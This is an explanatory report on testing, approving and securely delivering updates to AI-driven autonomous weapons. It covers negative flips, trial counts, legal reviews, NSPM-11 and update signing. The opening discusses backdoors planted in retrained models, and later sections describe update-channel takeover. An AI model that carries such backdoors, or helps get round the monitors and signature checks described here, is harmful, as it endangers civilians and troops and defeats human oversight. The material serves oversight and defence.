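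Even a new test suite can't cover every backdoor. The National Academies report calls testing for all possible triggers intractable, and says testers can check only for threats that red teams, groups who play the enemy, have already found. Each retraining on new data also gives the enemy another chance to plant a backdoor. The report's alternative is a monitor that checks the model for poor performance in use. Testers make the model fail with a simulated backdoor and see whether the monitor detects it. Passing this test doesn't show that the model has no backdoors, and the monitor may react too late if the first sign of trouble is a missile launch.

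### Right before the update, wrong after it

An average can improve while the model starts failing on things it used to get right. Researchers call these new errors negative flips. The following invented results come from running an old and a new model on the same 1,000 pictures:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 660 | 40 |
| Old model wrong | 90 | 210 |

Accuracy has risen from 70 to 75 percent, but the new model could still be worse at recognising some targets. Suppose that 100 of the pictures show tanks under netting, and that these include all 40 negative flips, the pictures that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. If the old model recognised 80 of those tanks and the new one recognises none that the old one missed, the new model recognises only 40. An enemy who notices will put netting on more tanks, and the weapon's accuracy in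 the field will fall below the test average.

Some negative flips matter more than others. If the new model mistakes a bus for a tank when the old model recognised it correctly, the error could lead to an attack on civilians. New errors also catch crews by surprise. An operator who has learned that the weapon often misidentifies tractors will watch it closely near farms, but has no reason to do so near bus stations if the old model never made mistakes there.

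Developers can discourage negative flips during training by penalizing the new model whenever it departs from a correct answer the old one gave. This resembles Zhou and Hua's pseudo-replay, except that the penalty needn't preserve the old model's mistakes. If the penalty is too strong, the new model may learn little about tires.

Developers can also reduce negative flips by training several models and choosing the one with the fewest. According to the Department of Defense manual, training can produce different models from the same data because it involves random choices. Two retrained models might both get 750 pictures right, but one might have 40 negative flips and the other 15. Developers can instead average the outputs of several models so that their random differences partly cancel out. Averaging multiplies the computing the weapon has to do, unless developers then train a single model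 to imitate the group.

A force could also refuse any update that causes negative flips on a short list of critical pictures, such as ambulances and school buses. The rule would be easy to automate, but an update that passed could still misidentify an ambulance photographed from a new angle.

Negative flips, cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, are harder to count in live trials than on stored pictures. A fixed model normally gives the same answer every time for the same picture. On a test range, the light and the angle change between passes, so even the old version may recognise a tank on one pass and miss it on the next. Testers can fly the old version twice to see how many flips occur without any update.

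### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the old model recognises 70 percent of disguised tanks, and testers want to know whether the new one has fallen to 65 percent. They accept a 5 percent risk of reporting a change when there is none, and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall of that size. If every trial is independent, the number of trials they need for each version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

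p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, 0.70 and 0.65. The normal-curve values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5 percent risk and the 80 percent chance. The terms in square brackets measure how much single trials vary. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.4375 / 0.0025, or about 1,370 trials per version.

Smaller falls need far more trials:

| Fall in robust accuracy | Trials needed per version |
|---|---|
| 70% to 60% | 350 |
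| 70% to 65% | 1,370 |
| 70% to 68% | 8,400 |
| 70% to 69% | 33,000 |

A computer can process thousands of stored pictures quickly, but on a range limited to 20 passes a day, 1,370 trials of each of the two versions would take 137 days. By then, the enemy may well have switched to another disguise.

With only 300 trials per version, testers would detect the five-point fall about a quarter of the time. If they then report no significant difference, a commander could easily take this to mean that nothing got worse. A safer rule requires evidence that accuracy fell by less than five points. With about 1,040 trials per version, an update that left accuracy unchanged would pass this test 80 percent of the time, and one that lowered it by five points would pass only 5 percent of the time.

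Testers may see no failures when an error is rare, even if it is serious. If the new model makes no mistakes on 300 civilian vehicles, its true error rate could still be about 1 percent. At that rate, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or roughly 5 percent, so testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher. Dividing three by the number of trials gives approximately the same limit. A weapon with a 1 percent error rate that encountered 10,000 civilian vehicles would mistake about 100 of them for tanks.

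The fielded model in the earlier example made 20 such mistakes in 10,000, or 0.2 percent. Showing that a new model is no worse would take about 1,500 trials without a mistake. A model with half that error rate would have only a 22 percent chance of making no mistakes in 1,500 trials, so a rule that allows none would usually reject it. Testers can allow a few mistakes, but then they need more trials for the same confidence.

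All these figures assume independent trials, but video frames are far from independent. A drone that films one tank for two seconds may record 50 nearly identical pictures. If the correlation between the model's results on any two frames from the same pass is 0.5, then 1,370 frames from such passes provide about as much information as 54 independent trials.

The number of trials needed also depends on how many attacks are tested. If testers check 20 known attacks separately at the 5 percent level, they have up to a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm when the update has changed nothing. They can reduce that chance by using a stricter level for each attack, but detecting the five-point fall then takes about 2,600 trials per version for each attack, or 52,000 per version for all 20.

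### Testing both versions on the same pictures

Testers can save many trials by running the old and updated versions on the same pictures. In separate tests, one version may get more of the hard pictures by chance. With shared pictures, only those on which the two versions disagree help show which is better.

Suppose that on 8 percent of all the test pictures the old model is right and the new one is wrong, and on 3 percent the reverse is true. Accuracy again falls by five points, but testers need only about 340 pictures instead of 1,370 for each version. They need more if the models disagree more often. If the figures are 20 and 15 percent, accuracy still falls by five points, but detecting the fall takes about 1,100 pictures.

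A single flight can supply test data for both versions if testers record the sensor readings. This works well for the perception model alone but less well for the whole weapon, because the weapon's decisions affect what its sensors detect next. If the old version flew past a tank, the recording doesn't contain what the sensors would have detected had the new version turned toward it. Paired tests also reveal little about weaknesses the two versions share. If neither version was trained on tanks hidden in barns and the test suite has no pictures of them, the two may give the same results on the suite and both fail to recognize such a tank.

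### What simulation can add

In a simulator, the new version can act on its own decisions, and testers can repeat the same scene with different weather or a different disguise. They can also put the weapon in situations too dangerous to stage, such as a crowded street. The Department of Defense guidebook describes software that automatically varies lighting, terrain and sensor noise and can recreate the same variations for regression tests. Other programs search for conditions in which a small change makes the weapon behave very differently. Testers can then use their limited live trials on those conditions.

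Running more simulated trials doesn't correct an unrealistic simulator. After a million runs, the statistical margin of error on an accuracy of 70 percent is less than a tenth of a percentage point. But if the simulated tires are cleaner and rounder than real ones, the figure may still be ten points too high. The Pentagon requires testers to validate simulators before relying on them. After a new disguise appears, testers must therefore compare the simulation with real tanks and tires, which the force may have had for only a few days.

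Analysis on paper can find faults that a simulator's designers never thought to include. The guidebook reports that experts examined an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network before its flight tests. They mapped who or what controlled each action and looked for ways each command could be unsafe, such as coming too late. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory safety processes, yet the experts found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. Some of the issues involved unclear handovers between the human and the software. An update that changes when a weapon signals for human help could create the same problem, even if the weapon's perception model scored perfectly.

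### Continuous testing and automated evidence

The Pentagon's newest software rules are meant to make much of this testing routine. DoW Instruction 8430.01, the September 2026 instruction on mission software, directs developers to test continuously instead of only at the end, and to automate as much testing as practical so that they get results with every code change. Operational testers must plan tests early and observe development. They must also accept automated results and data from systems in use if that evidence is realistic enough. The instruction covers embedded software and firmware, so it applies to much more than office systems.

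For the tires, an automated system could run the suite as soon as the new model finished training. It could process the stored photographs, regenerate the digital attacks and list every negative flip. The engineers would quickly learn whether the model had forgotten thermal camouflage, and could retrain it before anyone booked a test range.

Under the instruction, automation provides only part of the evidence. Independent government teams must still run periodic cyber tests. Developers must also carry out adversarial security tests on the automated build system and the code archive as well as the running software, because an intruder who controls the build system could alter an update after it passes its tests.

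Build provenance, a verifiable history of where software came from and how it was built, addresses the same danger. It helps to show that the file on the weapon is the one that passed the tests, but not how well the model recognises buses. It may also be harder to check for a neural network than for ordinary code. An independent team can sometimes rebuild a program from its source code and compare the two files, but retraining a model on the same data may produce a different one unless the team also reproduces every random choice.

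Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that the instruction also allows developers to use AI to write code, but requires them to treat the result as unverified. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for safety or security. This review could become a bottleneck, because AI speeds up writing a fix much more than it speeds up careful human review.

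Some testers doubted that continuous testing could extend to realistic operations. *Test Design Policies and Practices* (Beyrodt, 2023), a presentation by a test design director, states that continuous operational testing of a system with AI "is not executable" and instead lists regression tests of the AI as part of follow-on operational testing. The 2025 guidebook is more favorable to continuous testing but warns that it gets harder as systems grow, that contracts may not support it and that Pentagon policy didn't always allow for it. The new instruction deals mainly with policy and can't ensure that a test range is available every time a developer changes a model.

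Both views may be right about different tests. Running a model on stored pictures after every change is cheap. Flying drones against real tanks, with real jamming and trained crews, is slow and expensive, so a force will probably do it only for larger updates or for several small ones together. Many small updates could then each pass the automated tests but together leave the weapon very different from the version last tested in a live trial. Testers can reduce this risk by comparing each new version with that one as well as with the version just before it.

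### Who does the testing?

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, roughly half its previous government staff. In his memorandum, Hegseth argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and slowed the delivery of weapons, and he estimated that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, objected that the smaller office might not be able to oversee critical programmes properly.

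The armed services still have their own test agencies, which carry out most operational tests. The cut affected the office that checks whether those tests are adequate. Under the 2023 directive, that office also decides how much testing a changed autonomous weapon needs. Because the rules leave so much to the office's judgment, a shortage of experienced staff could matter more for neural networks than for conventional weapons.

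Demand for testing has probably grown since then. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In November Hegseth issued guidance meant to reform the lengthy approval process for buying and fielding weapons against drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The September software instruction also creates work for testers, who must now join early in development instead of near the end.

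A serious argument for faster testing is that the enemy can exploit the old model's weakness until the new one arrives. If the old model misses 80 percent of tanks with tires on them, it would make little sense to wait months for proof that the update lowered accuracy by less than one point. Duplicate tests and approval queues prolong the exposure without adding evidence.

But a shorter test is useful only if it can still detect the errors that matter. A few hundred pictures may be enough to show that a model now recognises most tanks with tires on them, because that improvement is large. Showing that it mistakes fewer than one bus in 1,000 for a tank would take about 3,000 trials without a mistake. A force in a hurry could reasonably accept limited evidence about whether the model has become slightly worse at recognising tanks in an old disguise, and insist on much more evidence about errors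 that endanger civilians.

Automation can take over the repetitive part of this work, but people are still needed to invent attacks the developers didn't expect and to judge whether a simulator resembles the battlefield. The guidebook recommends that red teams keep attacking weapons after fielding, since complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the most serious failures are very rare. This requires a lasting commitment of skilled staff, and more of them for each additional version in use.

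## When does an update need new approval or a new legal review?

A force needs more than good test results to use an updated weapon. In the United States, some autonomous weapons need senior review, which is approval by top Pentagon officials. Every weapon needs a legal review, in which military lawyers assess whether it is lawful. Different kinds of change reopen the two reviews, so an update may need both, one or neither.

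| | Senior review | Legal review |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Three senior officials before development and three before fielding | Military lawyers, in the Army's case at a central office |
| Main question | Does the design leave room for human judgment, and is the test evidence good enough? | Would the law prohibit this weapon? |
| Weapons covered | Autonomous weapons, with some exemptions | All weapons |
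| Changes that reopen it | A substantial difference that falls outside the earlier approval | Under Army rules, a substantial change in intended use or expected effects |
| Urgent cases | The deputy secretary of defense can waive it | The senior-review waiver doesn't remove the separate duty to carry it out |

### The Pentagon's senior review

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires approval before formal development and again before fielding. The first approval must come from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Before fielding, the officials must verify, among other things, that somebody will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, its input data and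 how units use it.

A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if it differs substantially enough to fall outside the scope of the earlier approval. The difference must be in its algorithms, intended missions, operating environments, or intended targets, or in the countermeasures that planners expect from the enemy.

Four groups of weapons are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
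- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations, again only against equipment;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

Engineers could replace the recognition model in an exempt ship-defence gun without triggering a senior review. But if an update changes a setting so that a semi-autonomous weapon can choose its own targets, the weapon may lose its exemption and need senior review for the first time. Commanders in the field are not allowed to make that change without approval.

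### The tires under the Pentagon's test

Suppose that the weapon in the tires scenario went through senior review before fielding, and that engineers have now retrained its perception model.

| What might differ | In the update for the tires | Substantially different? |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | The same network with new parameters | Unclear |
| Missions | Destroying tanks in a set area, as before | No |
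| Environments | The same | No |
| Targets | Tanks, as before | No |
| Expected countermeasures | Tires, in addition to earlier disguises | Depends on the first approval |

The directive doesn't define "algorithms" or "substantially", so people could disagree about whether retraining a network changes its algorithm. The network still performs the same sequence of calculations, but almost every number in those calculations changes, along with some of the answers.

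Whether an update to handle a new countermeasure needs new approval depends on how officials worded the original approval. Tires used to disguise a vehicle fall within an approval that covers "visual disguises of armoured vehicles", but arguably not within one that covers only netting and thermal camouflage. A typical update of this kind probably needs no new senior review, but a programme office that wants to be sure should ask for broad wording before the weapon is fielded.

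The directive applies this test only to modified versions. When the enemy starts using tires, an unexpected countermeasure that defeats the weapon, the original version stays approved, but a repaired version might need a new review. A force could therefore face more paperwork for fixing the weapon than for leaving it unchanged. Other duties partly make up for this, because commanders must use a weapon consistently with its testing and approval, and its owner must watch for changes that call for new tests.

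If an update needs senior review, the two-stage procedure suits it poorly. Formal development begins at a major milestone in a weapon's design, and a model that engineers retrain in two days never passes one. Read literally, the directive requires three officials to approve the start of the retraining and three to approve the result.

The armed services initially decide whether to submit an update, and they can ask a Pentagon working group for advice on whether a weapon needs senior review. The directive calls for a written record when a service decides that a weapon is exempt, but not when it decides that a modification is too small to need review. Outsiders can't check how the services apply the test because the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons go through the process, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

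In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials involved can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive senior review. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must give the reasons, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. The requirement also covers waivers under any later directive.

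A waiver would save time on an urgent fix, but it removes only the senior review. The duties to test changes and to carry out legal reviews are in other parts of the directive.

### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The article doesn't specify how to conduct this review or mention modified weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to weapons reviews explains how to conduct them and also covers weapons modified after passing a review, but it doesn't bind states.

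The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. McKee and Colclough, in their Lieber Institute post, add that lawyers don't generally regard Article 36 as customary law, which binds even states outside a treaty. But they point out that the United States was reviewing weapons before the protocol existed, and that other commitments imply some duty to review. A state that has promised not to use unlawful weapons needs a way to find out which weapons are unlawful.

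For the US armed forces, the detailed requirements therefore come mainly from Pentagon policy. One directive requires a legal review of all new or modified weapons. Lawyers check whether the weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, or belongs to a prohibited category. They then consider how the force plans to use it and may recommend limits, training or rules of engagement.

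Retraining a model to handle the tires doesn't alter the warhead, so the answers on suffering and prohibited categories should stay the same. The question about indiscriminate weapons is harder because the update replaces the perception model. A weapon is inherently indiscriminate if nobody can direct it at a specific military target or limit its effects as the law requires. For an artillery shell, that depends largely on the gun and the fuse, but for an autonomous weapon it also depends on the perception model.

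Army Regulation 27-53 requires a new legal review for fewer modifications than the Pentagon's phrase "new or modified" would cover. According to McKee and Colclough, the original legal opinion lapses when soldiers modify a fielded weapon and substantially change its intended use or anticipated effects. The Army's National Security Law Division must then review the weapon again.

The retrained weapon is still meant to destroy tanks, but whether its effects have changed has to be measured. In the earlier example, a new model raised the share of buses that the weapon would attack from 2 to 9 in 1,000, although nobody intended this and the weapon's description hadn't changed. A lawyer who saw only the description would conclude that the old legal opinion still held.

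A lawyer can judge some updates only after the tests, so the legal decision comes near the end of the period when the weapon is exposed to the new attack. The law sets no maximum error rate. Nine errors in 1,000 might be tolerable for a weapon that targets tanks in an empty desert but not for one used near a bus station. A favourable legal opinion doesn't settle whether the weapon can be used near the bus station, because commanders must still distinguish civilians from military targets and take precautions in every attack.

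### Three ways to speed up legal reviews

McKee and Colclough think the Army's centralised legal reviews are too slow and call the process a single point of failure. They give no figures for how long reviews take, so it is hard to say how much of the exposure window is due to legal review. They propose three remedies, which a force could combine.

Unit lawyers could do preliminary reviews. In peacetime, a brigade's lawyer might draft a review while soldiers experiment with a weapon, and the central office would complete it after the Army buys the weapon. In combat, lower levels would get more power to approve. A unit's lawyer can talk directly to the people who found the tires and to those who will use the fix.

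But a brigade is unlikely to have a specialist who can interpret negative flips or notice that a test used too few buses. Its lawyer also works beside a commander who may be losing soldiers to the tanks that the weapon ignores. Two brigades could reach different conclusions about the same model. A preliminary review saves time only if the unit may use the weapon before the central office finishes its own review, and the office might then find a mistake after the weapon has already killed someone.

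McKee and Colclough's second remedy is to delegate some reviews to theater commands, which run operations across a region. The central office might review a basic weapon once and leave the theater's lawyers to check modifications. A theater command has more specialists than a brigade, and its staff know more than officials in Washington about local traffic, buildings and enemy disguises. McKee is the senior lawyer of such a command, US Army Europe-Africa, so he has first-hand knowledge of the problem, but his office would also gain authority under the proposal.

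The danger is that small updates can each pass their tests but add up to a large change. Suppose a theater allows any update that raises the rate of mistakes about civilian vehicles by no more than a tenth. If every update raises the rate by the full tenth, 20 mistakes in 10,000 become 52 after ten updates. No single update looked substantial, but nobody approved a weapon with that error rate. The lawyers can prevent this by comparing every version with the one the central office reviewed. Commands in Europe and the Pacific might still end up with different models under the same name, each with its own test record.

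McKee and Colclough also want the Army to define a substantial modification more strictly, and they ask when retraining on new enemy tactics needs a new review. A definition based on measured behaviour would work better than one based on the number of changed parameters, because a single new threshold can matter more than retraining that shifts every parameter slightly. For example, the definition could require a new review when an update could raise civilian errors above a stated limit.

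Their third remedy keeps the reviews in the central office but adds a board that sets priorities and fast-tracks critical cases, with AI software to help sort the requests. This would preserve expertise and consistent standards, but the office would remain a single point of failure. Suppose 15 requests arrive each week and the office can finish ten reviews. If four are urgent, the board can put them first, but if 12 are urgent, which is plausible in a major war, the backlog of urgent cases grows by two a week.

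AI screening could reduce the number of requests that reach the lawyers, but its most dangerous errors would be hard to see. If ten of 500 updates in a year need a full review and the software flags only nine of them, one changed weapon reaches the field without that review. The Army could measure how often this happens by having lawyers review a random sample of the updates the software cleared.

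### Review evidence in every release

All three remedies would work better if lawyers received the evidence along with the update. At present a lawyer may have to ask the developers what changed, wait for test results and then work out which parts of the old opinion they affect. A programme office could instead attach a standard file to each release. For the tires, the file might contain:

- the version that lawyers last reviewed, and everything that has changed since;
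- the new model's mistakes about civilian vehicles, with the number of trials behind the figure;
- its results against every known disguise, including any negative flips;
- the conditions in the legal opinion, such as a limit on where the weapon may operate, and whether the update affects them.

Automated tests can supply much of this within hours, but lawyers would first have to write testable conditions into their opinions. For example, an opinion could require that the weapon mistake no more than 20 civilian vehicles in 10,000 for tanks in the approved test scenes. That is easier to check after an update than "the weapon distinguishes tanks from civilian vehicles", although proving it still takes many trials.

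A complete file could also give false comfort. The developers who want the update approved would assemble much of the evidence, and they might overlook an important case, such as ambulances with equipment on the roof. Some legal judgments also can't be made from test results alone. Whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive depends on the military advantage of a particular attack, so engineers can't settle that question in a file written in advance. The file is probably most useful for helping lawyers clear routine updates quickly, so they can spend their time on the few that change the weapon's behaviour toward civilians.

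### Approving changes in advance

A force could also approve a range of changes before it knows which ones it will need. Medical regulators already do this. Since late 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without asking the FDA again.

Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, such a plan should have three parts. The first describes the planned changes. The second is a protocol for how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update, and what results the new version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. For example, the maker of software that detects bleeding in brain scans might get permission to retrain it on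 images from new scanners, as long as it still detects a stated share of cases. The plan doesn't cover a new version that fails the test, and it generally doesn't cover a change to the device's intended use.

A similar plan for a weapon might look like this:

| Part of the plan | For a weapon that attacks tanks |
|---|---|
| Changes approved in advance | Retraining to recognise approved types of tank under new visual disguises |
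| Changes that need a new review | New types of target, larger operating areas, less human supervision |
| Tests the new version must pass | No more mistakes about civilian vehicles than the limit allows; no large loss against earlier disguises |
| Comparison | The version that officials first approved, as well as the latest one |
| If the update fails in use | Return to the earlier version and report the failure |

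The Pentagon may not need a new rule for senior officials to approve future versions of a weapon in advance. Under the Department of Defense's directive, a modified weapon needs a new senior review only if it falls outside what officials previously approved, and the directive does not prohibit them from approving a clearly described range of versions. McKee and Colclough suggest a similar approach for legal reviews, with one central review of a basic weapon and local checks on modifications.

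The comparison with medicine is weakest when it comes to the enemy, who will deliberately try to confuse a weapon's model. A hospital's new scanner may also confuse a model, but only by accident, and a manufacturer can list the scanners that are coming onto the market. Because a force can't list the disguises an enemy will invent, a weapon's plan would have to set limits on what the new model may do instead of naming each attack. Those limits would also have to stay secret. Publishing the plan for a brain scanner doesn't harm patients, but an enemy who read a weapon's plan would learn which countermeasures force the Pentagon into a slow new review.

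Hospitals also find out more about their mistakes than the military does. A doctor usually looks at the scan as well, and later tests may reveal bleeding that the software missed. After a strike, it may be impossible to establish what the weapon's sensors detected, and the people it wrongly attacked live in another country and can't easily report an error to the Pentagon. The FDA is more independent too, since it doesn't make or use the devices it judges, whereas the Pentagon would be approving changes to its own weapons.

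These differences are reasons to keep the plan narrow. Advance approval is easiest to defend for retraining on new disguises of targets that the weapon may already attack, with a fixed limit on mistakes about civilians. It is much less suitable for updates that add targets or reduce supervision.

### NSPM-11 and control over the vendor

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, an order to speed up military use of AI. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise its directive on autonomous weapons and required it to review the directive every year after that.

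The memorandum also requires the government to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that US forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* explains that an AI company could no longer withdraw a deployed model on its own, even if it had safety concerns about how the military was using the model.

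The clause followed a dispute with the AI company Anthropic. According to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the company had refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk.

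The clause requiring the government's approval has clear advantages for security updates. A company that can change a weapon's model at will can also change it by mistake, and an intruder who breaks into the company could use the same channel. With government approval, somebody outside the company should also know which version each weapon runs, which is necessary for telling whether the tests and legal opinions still apply.

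This requirement could add another delay. If a vendor discovers that a disguise defeats its model, it can write the fix but can't install it until an official agrees. The memorandum sets no deadline for the official's answer and doesn't define "materially". An update can therefore face three vague thresholds: whether the weapon differs substantially from what officials approved, whether its use or effects have changed substantially, and whether the vendor has modified it materially. Retraining for the tires might well count as a material modification even if it needs neither a new senior review nor a new legal opinion. A single decision that applied all three tests to the same evidence would save time.

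In practice, the government will also depend on the vendor's cooperation. Under the memorandum, agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. If the Pentagon drops a vendor without obtaining its training data, tools and know-how, the fielded model will keep running, but there may be nobody who can retrain it when the enemy finds a new disguise.

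### Has the Pentagon revised the directive?

The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. That week, the Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI mandate* treated the revision as still to come. There seems to have been no public report since then that the Pentagon has issued it, though it could have done so without one. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the Pentagon must tell the defence committees in Congress about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons. The 2023 text therefore remains the only public version of the test for modified weapons, and it is unknown whether a revised directive would make that test stricter, looser or clearer.

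The revision could also change which updates count as changes to a weapon. CSIS proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Retraining a model on a distant server could then count as modifying a weapon, even if nobody touched the drone. Just Security favours a limited update to the existing definitions over an overhaul.

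In a letter published a week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, objected to a rushed revision (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians. He also warned that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into such an attack so that the country where it happened would stop American forces from using its bases or airspace. Gallego asked Hegseth how the Pentagon was balancing rapid adoption against the risk of such manipulation, and whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory.

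Gallego's argument supports careful review of changes to what a weapon may attack, but not slow review of every change. If an enemy has already found a way to make a weapon fire at friendly troops, delaying the fix prolongs the danger he describes. An annual revision of the directive can improve the rules under which officials decide on each fix, but it can't replace those decisions, because enemies change their methods within weeks or months.

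Congress was considering its own rules. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the annual defence bill on 10 June. Liang reports that the bill would write the existing senior review into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it by revising its own directive. The bill would also require weapons to record how they selected targets, and set up a repository of failures and near misses. The records and the repository could help reviewers find out whether an update had changed a weapon's behaviour in the field. The House committee's version was less detailed and left more to the Pentagon, and over the summer it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would survive.

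If Congress put the senior review into law along with a vague test for which modified weapons need it, the Pentagon would need Congress to correct the test. The law could avoid this by requiring the review but letting the Pentagon define and publish the test.

### Weapons that learn, and the UN talks

France and China are parties to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 binds them. Both have singled out weapons that change themselves. In 2021 the French defence ministry's ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it described partly by their ability to change their own operating rules beyond a set framework, especially the rules for engaging targets. An official update that engineers test and commanders approve is different because people still decide the rules.

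In a 2018 position paper for the UN talks, China listed five characteristics of the lethal autonomous weapons it was concerned about. One is "evolution", in which a weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect. Another is that the weapon cannot be stopped once it has started. If a weapon must have all five, the category is very narrow, because it excludes learning weapons that can be stopped and weapons that are retrained only in a laboratory.

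The French and Chinese positions thus mainly concern adaptation during use, which raises a harder legal problem than official updates do. A lawyer can review an official update before soldiers install it, but a weapon that changes its own model during a mission may fire using a version no lawyer has reviewed.

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019 its members endorsed 11 guiding principles. One repeats the duty to review a "new weapon" but does not define when an update makes an old weapon new. States were still sharply divided when the first session of 2026 ended on 6 March, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Several wanted a binding requirement for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life.

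Such a requirement would probably cover updates, because a weapon's life includes every version that a force fields. A state could have to show that people still understand and control the weapon after retraining, even when the change is too small to require a new review under national rules. The negotiators were to prepare recommendations for a conference in November 2026, but they work by consensus, so a single state that wants to avoid this duty can keep it out of the text.

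## How can an update reach a weapon without becoming an attack?

After testing and approving an update, a force still has to get it from the developer's servers into each weapon's memory. Tires fool a weapon only when its sensors are pointed at a tank that carries them, but an enemy who controls the update channel can change what every weapon treats as a target, remove the limits on where the weapons may fire, or disable them.

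In 2020, intruders attacked the US government by putting malware into an update of system-management software from the company SolarWinds. The attack affected computers in the Departments of Defense, State, Homeland Security, Treasury, Commerce and Energy, according to a white paper from Uptane, an open project that designs secure software updates for vehicles.

Uptane builds on The Update Framework, a general design that engineers began developing in 2009. Both designs rest on the assumption that attackers will eventually steal a key or break into a server, and they limit the damage this can do. The Uptane standard is mainly for cars and trucks, but it names military ground vehicles and autonomous aircraft as possible uses. There seems to be no public list of weapons that use either design.

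### Signatures and keys

A digital signature lets a weapon check who approved a file and whether anyone has changed it since. The signer's computer condenses the file into a number called a hash, which almost certainly changes if anyone alters even one of the model's parameters. It then combines the hash with a private key to produce the signature. The weapon carries the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them.

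RSA, one of the signature methods that The Update Framework supports, uses remainders to sign and check files. In a toy version, the public key is 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign a file whose hash is 4, the signer computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The weapon computes 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the file's hash. If an enemy alters the file so that its hash becomes 5, the check fails. Anyone can work out this private key by splitting 33 into 3 × 11, so real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long.

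If one key signs everything, whoever steals it can send any weapon a false update. The Update Framework therefore gives separate keys to four roles.

| Role | What it signs | What a thief could try with its key |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that the weapon should trust | Replace the keys of every other role |
| Targets | The hashes and sizes of approved files | Approve a false file |
| Snapshot | The current version numbers of the lists of approved files | Combine lists that don't belong together |
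| Timestamp | The hash of the newest snapshot | Hide new releases |

The timestamp key has to stay on a connected server because an automated process uses it often. The root and targets keys can stay offline, for example on a device in a safe, where someone who breaks into the server can't reach them. The holders of the targets key can also let a supplier sign for some files, so that a radio maker's key works for radio software but not for the perception model.

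Uptane adds another check, because manufacturers need to send different software to different vehicles. Its image repository holds all the approved software, which people sign with offline keys. Its director repository selects what each vehicle should install next, based on the vehicle's report of its current software, and signs those instructions with keys kept on a connected server. A vehicle that does full verification installs a file only if both repositories have signed for it. An intruder who takes over the director can therefore send genuine files in harmful combinations, such as a new perception model with old decision rules, but can't add a false file.

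Some small processors can check only one signature, and Uptane lets them rely on the director alone. An intruder who has the director's key and can reach the vehicle's internal network could make such a processor install anything. A weapon's designers would have to ensure that no such processor controls anything dangerous.

### How many people must sign?

Each role can require signatures from several people. Uptane's deployment guide suggests requiring five of eight administrators to sign a change to the root list, and three of four to sign the image repository's list of approved files. More keys wouldn't help the director's automated roles, because an intruder on the server could use all of them.

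The next table shows the effect with invented numbers. It assumes that thieves have a 2 percent chance of stealing each key in a year, that each signer has a 70 percent chance of being available within an hour, and that these events are independent.

| Signatures required | Chance that thieves get enough keys | Chance that enough signers are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2% | 70% |
| 3 of 4 | 0.003% | 65% |
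| 3 of 8 | 0.04% | 99% |
| 5 of 8 | 0.00002% | 81% |

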